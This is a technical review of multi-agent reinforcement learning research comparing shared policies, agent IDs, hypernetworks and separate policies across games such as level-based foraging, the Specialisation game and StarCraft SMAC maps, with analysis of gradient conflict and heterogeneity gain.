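Whether a team gains from different behaviour can depend on whether each agent can divide its effort, as two games show. In a team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders with equal armies spread their troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent. Only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so the team does equally well if every commander uses the average allocation, and different behaviour brings no gain. In level-based foraging, agents on a grid collect food, and an item of level L requires at least L equally skilled agents on its cell. Again only the total matters, but an agent cannot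 stand on two cells at once. Four agents facing two items of level 2 can collect both at once if they split into pairs, but only one if they all go to the same cell.

### Testing the predictions

The best possible reward for a trained team is unknown, so Amir and colleagues estimated the gain by training two teams with a multi-agent version of PPO, one with separate policies and one with a plain shared policy. The measured gain is the first team's reward minus the second's. Unlike the theoretical gain, it can be negative if the separate networks learn badly.

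The first test was a one-step game with four agents, four tasks and nothing to observe. When agents could divide their effort between tasks, the gains after 12 million training steps, averaged over nine runs, were 0.69 for an outer min with an inner max and 0.72 for an outer mean with an inner max. The theory predicts 0.75 for both. The other seven combinations were within 0.04 of zero. The lowest, −0.037, was for an outer max with an inner min, where all agents have to commit to the same task. This small loss may arise because separate networks have to learn to agree, while agents that share a network agree automatically. When each agent had to choose a single task, all nine gains matched the predictions exactly.

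Those exact matches depend on agents with a shared policy all making the same choice. With an outer min and an inner max, the measured gain was 1, so the shared team must have earned nothing. Yet four agents that share a policy and choose tasks at random would cover all four tasks 9.4% of the time, as in the permutation game. The difference is larger with an outer mean, where four random choices cover 68% of the tasks on average and four identical choices cover 25%. Measured against the random team, the gain from specialising would be 0.32 instead of 0.75. The heterogeneity gain can therefore overstate what a team loses by sharing a policy that randomises.

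The other tests involved movement over many steps. In multi-goal capture, agents move towards goals, and their effort on each goal depends on how close they are to it. Amir and colleagues trained teams for 30 million steps, with nine runs per combination, and found positive gains only for an inner max with an outer min or mean, as the theory predicts for divisible effort. With an outer min and an inner max, two agents with a shared policy headed for the midpoint between the goals, while agents with separate policies each went to a different goal. The agents with separate policies also curved away from the direct route, because the reward favoured being far from the other agent's goal as well as near one's own.

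In two-against-two tag, two learning agents chase two scripted ones through randomly placed obstacles. A chaser's effort on an escapee is 0 until it catches that escapee and 1 afterwards. With the same number of training steps and runs, the combinations that showed a gain were the ones the theory predicts for indivisible effort. Under an outer min and an inner max, chasers with a shared policy went after one escapee, while chasers with separate policies went after both. The game fits the theory less closely here, because a chaser that caught both escapees in turn would have an effort of 1 on each, which is more than the theory allows one agent. A larger version with eight chasers and three escapees also followed the predictions.

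Football was the hardest test, because only part of the reward had the form the theory assumes. Two learning agents started at midfield against a scripted defender that chased the ball. The team earned reward for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender away from it. Amir and colleagues added a second reward that treated staying near the ball and staying near the defender as two tasks. They trained each version for 120 million steps, with six runs per version.

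| Outer, inner operator | One-step game, divisible effort | One-step game, one task each | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| min, max | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.76 ± 0.72 |
| mean, max | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.18 ± 0.11 |
| mean, mean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.07 |
| min, min | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 ± 0.73 |

The football rewards are on a different scale, so only the signs are comparable across columns. The last two rows are controls. Separate policies did no better there on average, although they should have if football itself favoured a division of labour strongly enough. The mean-mean control is much more precise than the min-min control, which varied so much between runs that a moderate gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

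### When a shared network can see its teammates

In multi-goal capture, the agents with a shared policy went to the midpoint because they could not tell which of them should take which goal. Amir and colleagues then gave them a sensor that detected teammates within a radius, which the researchers increased in steps from 0 to 0.35. The researchers kept the outer min and inner max throughout and ran the experiment four times. As the radius grew, the measured gain from using different policies shrank and eventually disappeared. Agents sharing one network could now react to each other's positions and go to different goals.

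The theoretical gain stayed the same because the reward had not changed, but separate networks no longer had an advantage. A high heterogeneity gain therefore means that the agents should do different things, but whether they need separate policies or an agent ID to do so depends on what they can observe. In the one-step game, agents observe nothing, so a shared policy without agent IDs cannot use observations to give them different behaviour. StarCraft units can see nearby teammates, so even a battle that strongly favours different behaviour need not favour separate networks.

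### Searching for rewards that favour difference

Amir and colleagues also approached the question from the other direction, by letting an algorithm look for rewards with a large gain. Their method, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), works on a reward with adjustable parameters θ. In each round:

1. A team with separate policies and a team with a shared policy both play under the current reward.
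2. The algorithm subtracts the shared team's return from the other team's return.
3. It computes how a small change in θ would alter this difference, and moves θ in the direction that increases it.
4. Both teams continue training under the new reward.

The third step requires a differentiable simulator, one that lets the algorithm compute how changes in θ affect the return. In the experiments, this step lengthened a training round from about 15 seconds to 20. The algorithm can also move θ in the opposite direction to find rewards under which a shared policy is good enough.

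They ran the search on multi-goal capture with softmax operators, starting both at t = 0, which makes each a plain mean. Over 90 million steps and 13 runs, the search raised the inner t and lowered the outer one. This made the inner operator Schur-convex and the outer one Schur-concave, the combination that favours different behaviour according to the theory. In a further test with three runs, the search started from the opposite combination, with inner t = −5 and outer t = 5. After 100 million steps, the inner t had risen to about 23 and the outer t had fallen to about −17.

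At such values the softmax violates one of the theory's assumptions, because extra effort can lower a score. With t = 5, efforts of 1 and 0 score 0.993, while efforts of 1 and 0.1 score 0.990. A second search avoided this by using power sums, which raise each number to an exponent and add the results. The exponents started at 1 and could range from 0.3 to 6. The inner exponent again rose and the outer one fell, so the agreement with the theory does not depend on the softmax.

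Both searches adjusted only two numbers in a single game, and the theory already covered the kinds of reward they could find. The results show that the method works where the answer is known. Amir and colleagues intend the method for settings that the theory does not cover. It could also adjust a game's layout or physics, but they used it only on rewards.

### StarCraft as an illustration

Simplified StarCraft battles illustrate how the same reward can favour either identical or different behaviour, though Amir and colleagues did not test StarCraft. Suppose two Marines face two enemies, and both Marines must fire at an enemy to kill it in time. Firing at the same enemy removes it and its weapon, while firing at different enemies removes neither. This corresponds to the foraging game with level-2 items, where two agents gain nothing by splitting up. If one Marine could kill an enemy in time,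 the battle would correspond to the game with level-1 items, and the Marines should choose different targets.

The decoy tactic on corridor, by contrast, works better when agents split the roles. It needs both a decoy and fighters, which resembles an outer min. A single Zealot can do the luring, so a team in which everyone lures wastes most of its members.

However, the StarCraft reward has no term for luring. A decoy helps because of how the battle unfolds, especially because the Zerglings follow it, and nobody could have predicted that from the reward alone.

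### What the reward leaves out

The theory does not cover transition dynamics, the rules by which actions change the state, and Amir and colleagues list this as an open question. Their theorems compare allocations of effort as if the agents could adopt any of them at will. In a real task, an agent has to get into position first, and obstacles or teammates may be in the way. In Bettini and colleagues' narrow corridor, for example, one robot had to give way whatever form the reward took. Dynamics can also reduce the gain from different behaviour. If two food items stay where they are, a team that moves together can collect one after the other, so over a long episode it may lose only time.

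*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) studies this missing part in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup for a common reward. The paper predicts specialisation from how much faster two generalists, each making whole soups, would be than one. If two agents can do a step side by side, it goes twice as fast, but if there is room for only one, it goes no faster. When half the work is in steps with room for only one agent, the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/2), or 1.33. The smaller the speed-up, the more reason the agents have to divide the steps between them.

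In a controlled experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues varied the walls, number of pots and recipe in kitchens of 5 by 5 squares, which gave 140 usable cases. They trained pairs of agents in each and scored how much the two agents' mixes of actions differed, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. This score tended to be higher where the predicted speed-up was lower (correlation −0.667), and a classifier based on the predicted speed-up separated specialist from generalist pairs with 90.9% accuracy on test cases. In every kitchen, the agents earned their reward by delivering soup, so the form of the reward alone could not have predicted which pairs would specialise.

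These results describe how agents behaved after training, but agents sometimes specialise when it does not improve their performance. In a broader set of 3,200 kitchens, where the correlation was weaker at −0.486, about three quarters of the pairs specialised, and they did so more in larger kitchens even after accounting for bottlenecks. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that a fixed job is easier to learn when there is more to explore, and that training can produce specialists even where two generalists would be faster. The curvature theorems, by contrast, identify rewards under which specialists can earn more, but do not guarantee that training will find those specialists.

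## Small-game experiments on agent IDs

Terry and colleagues' proof that a shared policy with agent IDs can reproduce any set of separate policies has two steps.

Suppose first that no two agents can ever receive the same observation. Each observation then reveals whose it is, so a single policy can contain a separate rule for every agent. A designer can create this condition in any game by replacing each observation o with the pair (o, i), where i is the agent's ID. Two Marines that see exactly the same thing now receive (o, 1) and (o, 2), and the combined policy looks up the right rule:

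π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o)

If the separate policies π₁, …, πₙ are optimal, the combined policy is optimal too. Terry and colleagues describe this as a proof of convergence to optimal policies, but it shows only that an optimal shared policy exists. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds that policy.

### The Specialisation and Synchronisation games

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman et al., 2024) tested agent IDs on two games that reward opposite behaviour. In both, n agents each choose one of n actions, and an agent's reward depends on k, the number of agents, including itself, that choose its action. In the Specialisation game the reward is 1/k, so an agent earns 1 only if nobody else chooses its action. In the Synchronisation game the reward is 1/(n−k+1), so an agent earns 1 only if the whole team chooses the same action. The team's score is the average of its agents' rewards.

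With two agents, the Specialisation game differs from the XOR game only in that matching actions earn 0.5 instead of 0. A plain shared policy can earn at most 0.75 on average, which it does when each agent independently picks either action with equal probability.

An episode lasts ten steps, and at each step every agent sees what the whole team did at the previous one, so all agents have the same observation. Tessera and colleagues trained the networks for 10,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. The table gives average scores over ten runs. Its last column, calculated from the payoff rules, shows the expected score if agents picked every action with equal probability.

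| Game | Agents | Separate policies | Shared policy with agent ID | Plain shared policy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | 2 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Specialisation | 4 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Specialisation | 8 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Specialisation | 16 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Synchronisation | 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Synchronisation | 4 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
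| Synchronisation | 8 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Synchronisation | 16 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Separate policies did best in the Specialisation game, and plain sharing did best in the Synchronisation game. The ID policy came between them in both games, and with 16 agents it scored far below the best method in each.

The Specialisation scores are easier to interpret as a count of actions. If k agents choose the same action, each earns 1/k, so together they earn 1. The team's score is therefore the number of different actions it uses divided by the number of agents, n. With 16 agents, the plain shared policy scored 1/16, which means all 16 chose the same action. The ID policy used about two different actions, and separate policies used about ten.

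Sixteen agents choosing at random would use about ten different actions, so a count of ten is not by itself evidence of a division of labour. In the Synchronisation game, separate policies matched the random score at 4, 8 and 16 agents, so the separate networks in the larger teams may have learned almost nothing. They had little capacity to learn because Tessera and colleagues kept the total number of weights roughly equal across arrangements. Each of the 16 separate networks had about 1,100 weights, while the shared network with an ID had about 18,500.

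The plain shared policy's perfect Synchronisation score may not reflect learning either. All the agents had the same observation, so if the evaluation always took the network's most probable action, they would choose the same action even before training. That would also explain why two agents with a plain shared policy scored 0.50 in the Specialisation game, when choosing at random would have earned 0.75.

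The scores are still evidence against the ID policy, which did worse than random choice in the Specialisation game at every team size because the agents too often chose the same action. Even in teams of two, they acted differently only about 28% of the time. In the Synchronisation game, the policy did much better than chance in the larger teams. If one of 16 agents acts differently from the rest, the score falls to 0.47, so an average of 0.55 means that the whole team agreed at least some of the time, but not always.

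One reason may be that the ID is a small part of the input. The sizes of the 16-agent networks imply that 256 input numbers describe the team's previous actions. If these are one-hot vectors, 16 of the numbers are 1s, in the same positions for every agent. The ID adds a single 1 in a different position for each agent. So before training, the network receives almost the same input for every agent and will tend to choose the same action for all of them.

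### Gradient conflict

Tessera and colleagues trace the failure to gradient conflict, in which an update that helps one agent pushes the shared weights against an update that helps another. A very small network shows how this happens. Suppose two agents choose between actions 0 and 1, and the network gives agent i a score

sᵢ = w·o + vᵢ

The higher the score, the more likely agent i is to choose action 0. The weights w apply to the observation o, which is the same for both agents, and vᵢ is the weight on agent i's ID.

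Now suppose that agent 1 should choose action 0 and agent 2 should choose action 1. Training tries to raise s₁ and lower s₂. For the weights (w, v₁, v₂), the two gradients are

g₁ = (o, 1, 0) and g₂ = (−o, 0, −1)

Their sum is (0, 1, −1). The changes to w cancel, and only the ID weights move.

Researchers measure the conflict by the cosine similarity of the gradients, g₁·g₂ / (|g₁||g₂|). It is 1 when both updates point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and neither helps nor hinders the other, and −1 when they are exactly opposed. If the observation has m ones and the rest zeros, the similarity in this example is −m/(m+1), which is −0.67 for m = 2 and −0.94 for m = 16. Without an observation, m = 0 and the similarity is 0, because each agent changes only its own ID weight.

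If both agents should choose the same action, the signs agree and the similarity is m/(m+1). Both agents then push the shared weights in the same direction, which speeds up learning. This is why sharing helps in the Synchronisation game.

Even with a strong conflict, v₁ and v₂ in this example still move in the right direction, so the agents would eventually specialise. A negative similarity therefore means that much of the update is wasted, but learning can still succeed. The conflict can do more harm in a network with hidden layers, because the ID affects the output only through hidden units that also process the observation.

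To test this explanation, Tessera and colleagues removed the observation and gave the shared network only the ID. The network then did better in the Specialisation game at every team size, including teams of two and four, whose observations are short. The agents' gradients were nearly orthogonal without the observation, whereas their similarities were negative with it. The agents don't need the observation in this game because the best plan is for each to keep repeating its own action whatever the others did.

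The experiment is consistent with the conflict explanation but does not rule out others. Removing the observation also cut the 16-agent network from about 18,500 weights to 2,100 and took away an input that changes at every step while the agents are still learning. With two agents, however, the network shrank only from 74 weights to 42, and the improvement remained.

A one-step version of the game supports the same conclusion. The agents have nothing to observe, and a shared policy with IDs, again trained with REINFORCE, stays close to the best possible score with up to 32 agents. So neither the size of the team nor the need for 32 different actions is enough to make the policy fail. Problems arise when the network has to combine the ID with an observation.

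### Generating each agent's weights

Most tasks require agents to look at their surroundings, so discarding the observation is rarely an option. Tessera and colleagues instead use a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. It receives a vector eᵢ that identifies agent i and produces that agent's policy weights:

θᵢ = h_ψ(eᵢ)

The resulting policy then receives the observation as usual. All agents share the hypernetwork's weights ψ, but each acts with its own θᵢ.

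In the simplest version, eᵢ is the one-hot ID and h is linear. The hypernetwork is then a table with one row of policy weights per agent, plus a shared offset. Without the offset, this would be the same as training separate policies. In the other version, eᵢ is an embedding, a list of numbers that the algorithm learns, and the hypernetwork has a hidden layer, so agents share much more.

The gradient for the shared weights ψ is

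∇_ψ J = Σᵢ Dᵢ Zᵢ

with

Dᵢ = ∇_ψ h_ψ(eᵢ) and Zᵢ = E[ A · ∇_θᵢ log π_θᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) ]

Zᵢ is the change that would improve agent i's own policy, averaged over what it saw and did, with the advantage A as the measure of success. Dᵢ converts this into a change to the hypernetwork. It depends on the agent's identity and the current ψ, not on what the agent observed. The algorithm can therefore average out the randomness in each agent's experience before combining the agents' updates. Tessera and colleagues call this decoupling. In an ordinary network with an ID, every sample changes the shared weights directly, which mixes the effects of observation and identity.

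Decoupling can reduce conflict but does not rule it out, because the formula still adds up the agents' updates, and D₁Z₁ can point against D₂Z₂. In the Specialisation game, the version with a hidden layer still used the observation, and it had less conflict and scored higher than the ordinary ID network.

### Dispersion and Navigation

The hypernetwork also worked in a simulated physical task. In Dispersion, four agents move around a plane with four pieces of food, and each should collect a different one. Tessera and colleagues trained teams for 20 million steps with two versions of PPO, using ten runs for each. Separate policies learned the best behaviour. The shared policy with an ID settled on worse behaviour, and doubling its training to 40 million steps did not help. Both versions of the hypernetwork matched separate policies.

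The result for the linear version is weak evidence about sharing, because that version is so close to a set of separate policies. The version with a hidden layer is better evidence that a shared network can learn different behaviour. Hypernetworks have many weights, which could have explained their advantage. To check this, Tessera and colleagues enlarged the ordinary ID network until it had as many, but it still did worse.

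The experiments also measured how differently the agents behaved, by feeding the same observations to every agent's policy and comparing the action probabilities. Agents with hypernetworks differed from their teammates about as much as agents with separate policies did, and agents with an ordinary ID network differed less. The hypernetworks' gradients varied less from sample to sample, as expected from the decoupling argument.

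The ID did better in Navigation than in Dispersion. In Navigation, agents move to assigned goals and earn reward for getting closer. Each team had two, four or eight agents, and either all of them shared one goal, all had different goals, or only some shared a goal. With two or four agents, the ID policy did about as well as separate policies and hypernetworks, even when the goals differed. With eight agents, the hypernetworks did best. Tessera and colleagues think the ID did better in Navigation because the task rewards progress continuously.

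Navigation also differs from the problem of identical agents in a team because it assigns each agent a goal, so the agents don't have to work out who does what. Each agent can see all the goals and uses its ID to tell which is its own. Unlike StarCraft, both Navigation and Dispersion rewarded each agent individually.

The learned embeddings changed slightly with the task. They started out orthogonal, with an average distance of 1.0 between agents. After training in four-agent Navigation, the distance was 0.88 when all agents had the same goal and 1.01 when their goals differed.

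To check whether decoupling mattered, Tessera and colleagues fed the hypernetwork the observation as well as the embedding. Performance fell in Dispersion and in a task where 17 agents each control part of a simulated humanoid body. This drop is stronger evidence than the improvement from removing observations in the Specialisation game, because the network can still use everything the agent sees.

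*Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar weakness in CASH, a hypernetwork method that generates new policy weights at every step. In tests that included Navigation and Dispersion, CASH performed unsteadily, and some runs never reached a competitive reward. The paper attributes this to small fluctuations in the hypernetwork's output, which change the whole policy. Tessera and colleagues note that CASH also feeds observations into the hypernetwork, so the two findings may have the same cause.

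### Bridge

The ordinary ID solved another small game, Bridge, perfectly, although the results so far make it look unreliable. Two agents start at opposite corners of a grid, and each must cross a narrow bridge to reach the other's starting point. They cannot occupy the same square or swap places, so one has to step aside until the other has crossed. At every step, each agent receives a penalty proportional to its distance from its goal.

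Fu and colleagues trained each method three times, with what they describe as sufficient samples. The best possible reward is −0.48.

| Method | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Shared policy with agent ID | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| Plain shared policy | −0.64 | 0.02 |
| QMIX | −1.18 | 0.70 |
| QPLEX | −1.48 | 1.30 |

Adding an agent ID to the shared policy let the agents cross the bridge optimally instead of losing time there, and separate weights brought no further improvement. The shared policy with IDs and the separate policies both reached the optimum in every run, though there were only three runs. The two value decomposition methods did worse than the plain shared policy and varied widely between runs, which fits the proof that such methods cannot represent the payoffs of XOR.

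### Why the ID works in some games and fails in others

The number of agents alone doesn't seem to explain why the ID policy's results differed between Bridge and the Specialisation game. The policy did poorly in the Specialisation game even with two agents, the same number as in Bridge, and it did well with 32 when there was nothing to observe. Its Specialisation score was lowest with 16 agents, but the lowest possible score with n agents is 1/n, so part of the decline would occur whatever the network learned.

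Christianos and colleagues ran a test that separates the effect of the number of agents from the effect of the number of different behaviours they need. In blind-particle spread, each agent has a colour that it cannot see and must move to the landmark of that colour. With ten agents, the ID policy learned well when all had the same colour but did much worse with as few as three colours, even though the reward was dense and agents with separate policies learned the task easily.

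Christianos and colleagues tested whether the network was too small to hold several behaviours by enlarging it in proportion to the number of colours, from about 18,000 weights for one colour to eight times that for eight. The larger network also failed. They concluded that agents were interfering with one another's learning. Tessera and colleagues later measured this interference directly as gradient conflict. In Christianos and colleagues' test, agents of different colours also had observations in different formats, which made the task harder for the shared network than it would be with identical agents.

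The main comparison includes versions in which all observations have the same format. It also includes a warehouse task, in which robots see only the squares next to them and earn reward only for delivering a shelf of their own colour. The last column is for a method that gives each group of similar agents its own network.

| Task | Agents | Colours | Separate policies | Shared policy with agent ID | Plain shared policy | One network per group |
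|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-particle spread | 15 | 3 | −190 | −221 | −612 | −180 |
| Blind-particle spread | 30 | 3 | −385 | −444 | −1,301 | −370 |
| Blind-particle spread | 30 | 5 | −401 | −547 | −1,438 | −372 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| Warehouse | 8 | 2 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 20.9 |
| Warehouse | 16 | 2 | 0.3 | 21.3 | 1.0 | 32.3 |

With 30 agents in blind-particle spread, going from three colours to five hardly affected separate policies but lowered the ID policy's score by about 100 points. Tessera and colleagues repeated these tests and found a larger effect. With three colours, their ID policy scored −430 and separate policies scored −415. With five colours, the ID policy scored −835 and separate policies scored −403. For a shared network, then, the number of different behaviours matters more than the number of agents. Team size may still matter on StarCraft,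 where *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that a one-hot ID helped teams of 5 and 8 Marines but not a team of 27.

Reward density alone does not explain when the agent ID works. Bridge and Navigation give agents feedback at every step, and the ID works well there with small teams. The ID fails in Dispersion, where rewards are sparse. But it also does poorly in the Specialisation game, where rewards are dense, and in blind-particle spread, which also has dense rewards, it does worse as the number of colours increases.

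In the warehouse, sparse rewards favour the shared policy with agent IDs. Deliveries are so rare at first that separate policies learned almost nothing in the larger teams, because each network was trained only on its own robot's deliveries. The ID policy's average was far higher, although its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.7 for eight robots and 15.1 for 16. So a shared network can lose some performance to conflict and still outperform separate networks if they get too little reward to learn from.

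The failure in the Specialisation game was probably due partly to training with a basic method for only 10,000 steps. The algorithm and length of training cannot explain the failure in Dispersion, where the ID policy trained with PPO for up to 40 million steps.

Another possible cause is how much the agents' observations overlap. In the Specialisation game, all agents see the same thing, so only the ID distinguishes them, and any change to the weights on the observation affects them all alike. In Bridge, the agents start at opposite corners and have different goals. If their positions are enough to distinguish them for much of the game, they need the ID mainly to decide who goes first. That would make Bridge an easier test than its resemblance to XOR suggests. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these experiments varied the overlap while keeping the rest of the task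 fixed.

IDs can also matter when all agents have the same job. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a grid to reach a single goal. The agents each received a one-hot ID and shared one network, which learned the value of each action from individual rewards, without value decomposition. On small grids with few agents, the whole team often reached the goal. When Yamaguchi removed the IDs, this region of high success disappeared, and the success rate no longer depended on how crowded the grid was.

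The gradients also became several times larger without IDs. Yamaguchi suggests that agents with identical policies produce similar updates, so random errors add up instead of averaging out. If so, some disagreement between agents' updates can make learning steadier. The study shows that IDs help, but it did not compare shared networks with separate ones, so it can't show how much sharing a network hurts learning.

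### Sharing only some of the weights

If conflict comes from sharing weights between agents that need different behaviour, a natural remedy is to share only among agents that need the same behaviour. The method of Christianos and colleagues, selective parameter sharing, forms such groups before the main training begins:

1. The agents act at random, and the algorithm records their observations, actions and rewards.
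2. One network turns each agent's ID into a short code. A second network uses the code, the current observation and the action to predict the next observation and reward.
3. Agents for which the same action has similar consequences end up with similar codes. A clustering algorithm groups these agents, and each group trains its own shared policy.

This method did better than the ordinary ID in every row of the table above, and it uses far fewer networks than there are agents. In the coloured tasks it recovered the colours, although neither the agents nor the algorithm had access to them. Making too few groups lowered the reward, but making too many did little harm.

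However, the method has no basis for dividing identical agents on one team into groups. Six Zealots have the same abilities and the same reward, so before training nothing distinguishes a future decoy from a future fighter. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest grouping agents by the behaviour of their trained policies instead, which they leave to future work.

Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GradPS*, found that some neurons barely learn because the agents' updates cancel out. During training, their method makes several copies of each of these "futile" neurons and assigns each copy to a group of agents whose updates conflict little. Agents continue to share all the neurons on which they agree. Because the grouping depends on the agents' updates and not on their abilities, it could in principle separate identical agents once they start to learn different jobs.

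Conflict may also affect only part of what a neuron learns. *HPS* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) splits each update to a neuron's weights into a change of direction, which determines the input pattern the neuron responds to, and a change of scale, which determines how strongly it responds. Agents largely agreed on direction and disagreed on scale, so the method shares the directions and gives each agent its own scales. *Prism* (2026) similarly builds every agent's weights from the same components and lets each agent scale them differently.

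Sharing a policy can slow learning even when gradients don't oppose each other. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) found that when a single agent's policy has to cover many phases of a task, the phases' gradients are nearly orthogonal, so they dilute one another instead of cancelling.

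## StarCraft comparisons of shared and separate policies

In most of the small games that called for different behaviour, separate policies did at least as well as a shared policy with agent IDs. But when Fu and colleagues trained StarCraft teams on ten SMAC maps under all three arrangements, the shared policy with agent IDs had the highest win rate on nine.

All training runs used PPO and small networks with a recurrent layer, which gave every unit some memory of the battle. Each arrangement had six training runs per map. The tables below give the median win rate in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

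### Maps with one unit type

Five of the ten maps have a single type of allied unit.

| Map | Allied team | Shared policy with agent ID | Plain shared policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 89.1 (2.5) | 35.3 (2.1) | 44.4 (2.9) |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 88.3 (3.7) | 79.9 (4.8) | 11.4 (2.5) |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 100.0 (1.2) | 92.6 (2.4) | 82.2 (1.8) |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 Stalkers | 100.0 (0.6) | 96.7 (1.8) | 93.8 (1.8) |
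| 10m_vs_11m | 10 Marines | 96.9 (4.8) | 86.5 (2.3) | 78.4 (2.7) |

The ID matters most on 5m_vs_6m, where it raises the win rate from 35% to 89%. On the other four maps, it adds 3 to 10 percentage points to the win rate of plain sharing. The smallest gain, on 3s_vs_5z, is about one battle in a test of 32.

Identical units can therefore do well on most of these maps without an ID. On corridor, the plain shared policy won 92.6% of its battles. It could have achieved that win rate by having its Zealots block the passage together, or their observations and memories could have differed enough for one to act as a decoy while the others fought.

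Separate policies beat plain sharing only on 5m_vs_6m, by 9 points, and trailed it by 68 points on 6h_vs_8z. Separate networks can represent any behaviour that a shared one can, so the loss on 6h_vs_8z must come from training.

### Maps with several unit types

| Map | Allied team | Shared policy with agent ID | Plain shared policy | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 100.0 (0.7) | 99.0 (0.5) | 99.1 (0.9) |
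| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 100.0 (0.0) | 97.4 (1.0) | 99.1 (0.7) |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 96.9 (0.7) | 95.2 (1.5) | 80.4 (3.3) |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 84.4 (34.0) | 42.3 (4.0) | 37.8 (5.6) |
| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 90.6 (2.8) | 92.3 (1.9) | 13.0 (3.7) |

The first two maps are too easy to show a difference between the arrangements. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the ID doubles the median win rate, but the standard deviation of 34 points means at least one of the six runs did far worse than the median.

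MMM2 is the only map where the plain policy does as well as the one with the ID, even though its Medivacs, Marauders and Marines have different jobs. The units' observations may already reveal enough about their types. Separate policies have a win rate of only 13% on this map, so they can do poorly even on a task that requires units to behave differently.

### How far the table can be trusted

The three columns may not be strictly comparable. Nearly all the win rates for the ID policy are possible results of a 32-battle test, such as 96.9% (31 wins) and 90.6% (29 wins), or averages of two such results. Most of the win rates for the other two arrangements are neither. For example, no median of six such tests equals 35.3%. Fu and colleagues may have averaged the results differently or taken the columns from different sets of runs. Averaging could move a win rate by a few points. Different training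 settings could matter more, but the effect would have to be very large to explain the 54-point gap on 5m_vs_6m. The gap also has some independent support, since *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that IDs helped small teams of Marines.

Fu and colleagues gave the ID to the critic as well as the policy, and when agents had separate policies, each also had its own critic. These runs therefore don't show how much of the gain came through the critic. All StarCraft units receive the same reward, though, so a critic that sees the whole battle should have little need to know which unit it is evaluating.

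Fu and colleagues' 2022 results still look strong. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) tested a new value decomposition method, S2Q, on six hard maps. S2Q won 73.4% of battles on average and nearly 70% on 6h_vs_8z, while QMIX averaged 43.9%. Fu and colleagues' ID policy averaged about 90% on the five of those maps that they also used. The two studies use different kinds of algorithm and perhaps different amounts of training, so the comparison does not rank the methods.

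S2Q improved on QMIX through better exploration. On 6h_vs_8z, the Hydralisks first learn to stay out of danger, and shooting becomes the better choice only later in training. S2Q learns extra value functions for the second-best and third-best joint actions, and the agents agree on which one to follow during training. When each agent chose a function independently, the average win rate over the six maps dropped from 73.4% to 46.2%. A team can therefore fail on a hard map because its members never try a good plan together, even if their networks could carry it out.

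### Why separate networks fall behind

Separate networks avoid conflict between agents' updates, but each learns from only one unit's experience. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, analyse this trade-off for a simplified form of value learning. Their bounds on the error in the team's value include these terms:

Separate networks: √(ln N₀ / N)

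Shared network: √(ln N₀′ / (nN)) + ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ(Qᵢ* − Q̄*) ‖

Here n is the number of agents, N is the number of samples from each, and N₀ and N₀′ reflect how many different value functions the network can represent. Qᵢ* is the best value function for agent i, Q̄* is the best one for all agents to share, and wᵢ is agent i's weight in the team value.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, sharing divides the sampling error by √n, which is about 2.4 for six Hydralisks. But it adds a bias, the second term, which is zero if the same value function suits every agent. An agent ID could in principle remove this bias too, because the network can then compute different values for different agents while still learning from all their data. That would explain why the ID policy beats both alternatives on most StarCraft maps. Gradient conflict limits the benefit, but it does little harm if most of what the agents need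 to learn is the same.

This data advantage can confound experiments meant to test something else. *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (2026) notes that in a StarCraft scenario with three units, a single shared policy has three times as much data per parameter as three separate ones, so a difference in their win rates need not come from how the units behave.

Fu and colleagues attribute the weak results of separate policies to model size, and suggest that separate policies suit small teams. Their table only partly supports this. Compared with the ID policy, separate policies score 77 points lower on 6h_vs_8z (six units), 18 lower on 10m_vs_11m (ten units) and less than 1 lower on 1c3s5z (nine units). Map difficulty seems to matter at least as much as the number of units. On an easy map, one unit's experience may be enough to train its policy.

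Another possible cause is that simultaneous updates conflict with each other. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents in turn. They tested two methods of this kind on SMAC and SMACv2: HAPPO, which is based on PPO, and HATRPO, which limits the size of each update more formally. By the end of training, both had win rates comparable to or higher than those of the established methods, without sharing any policy weights.

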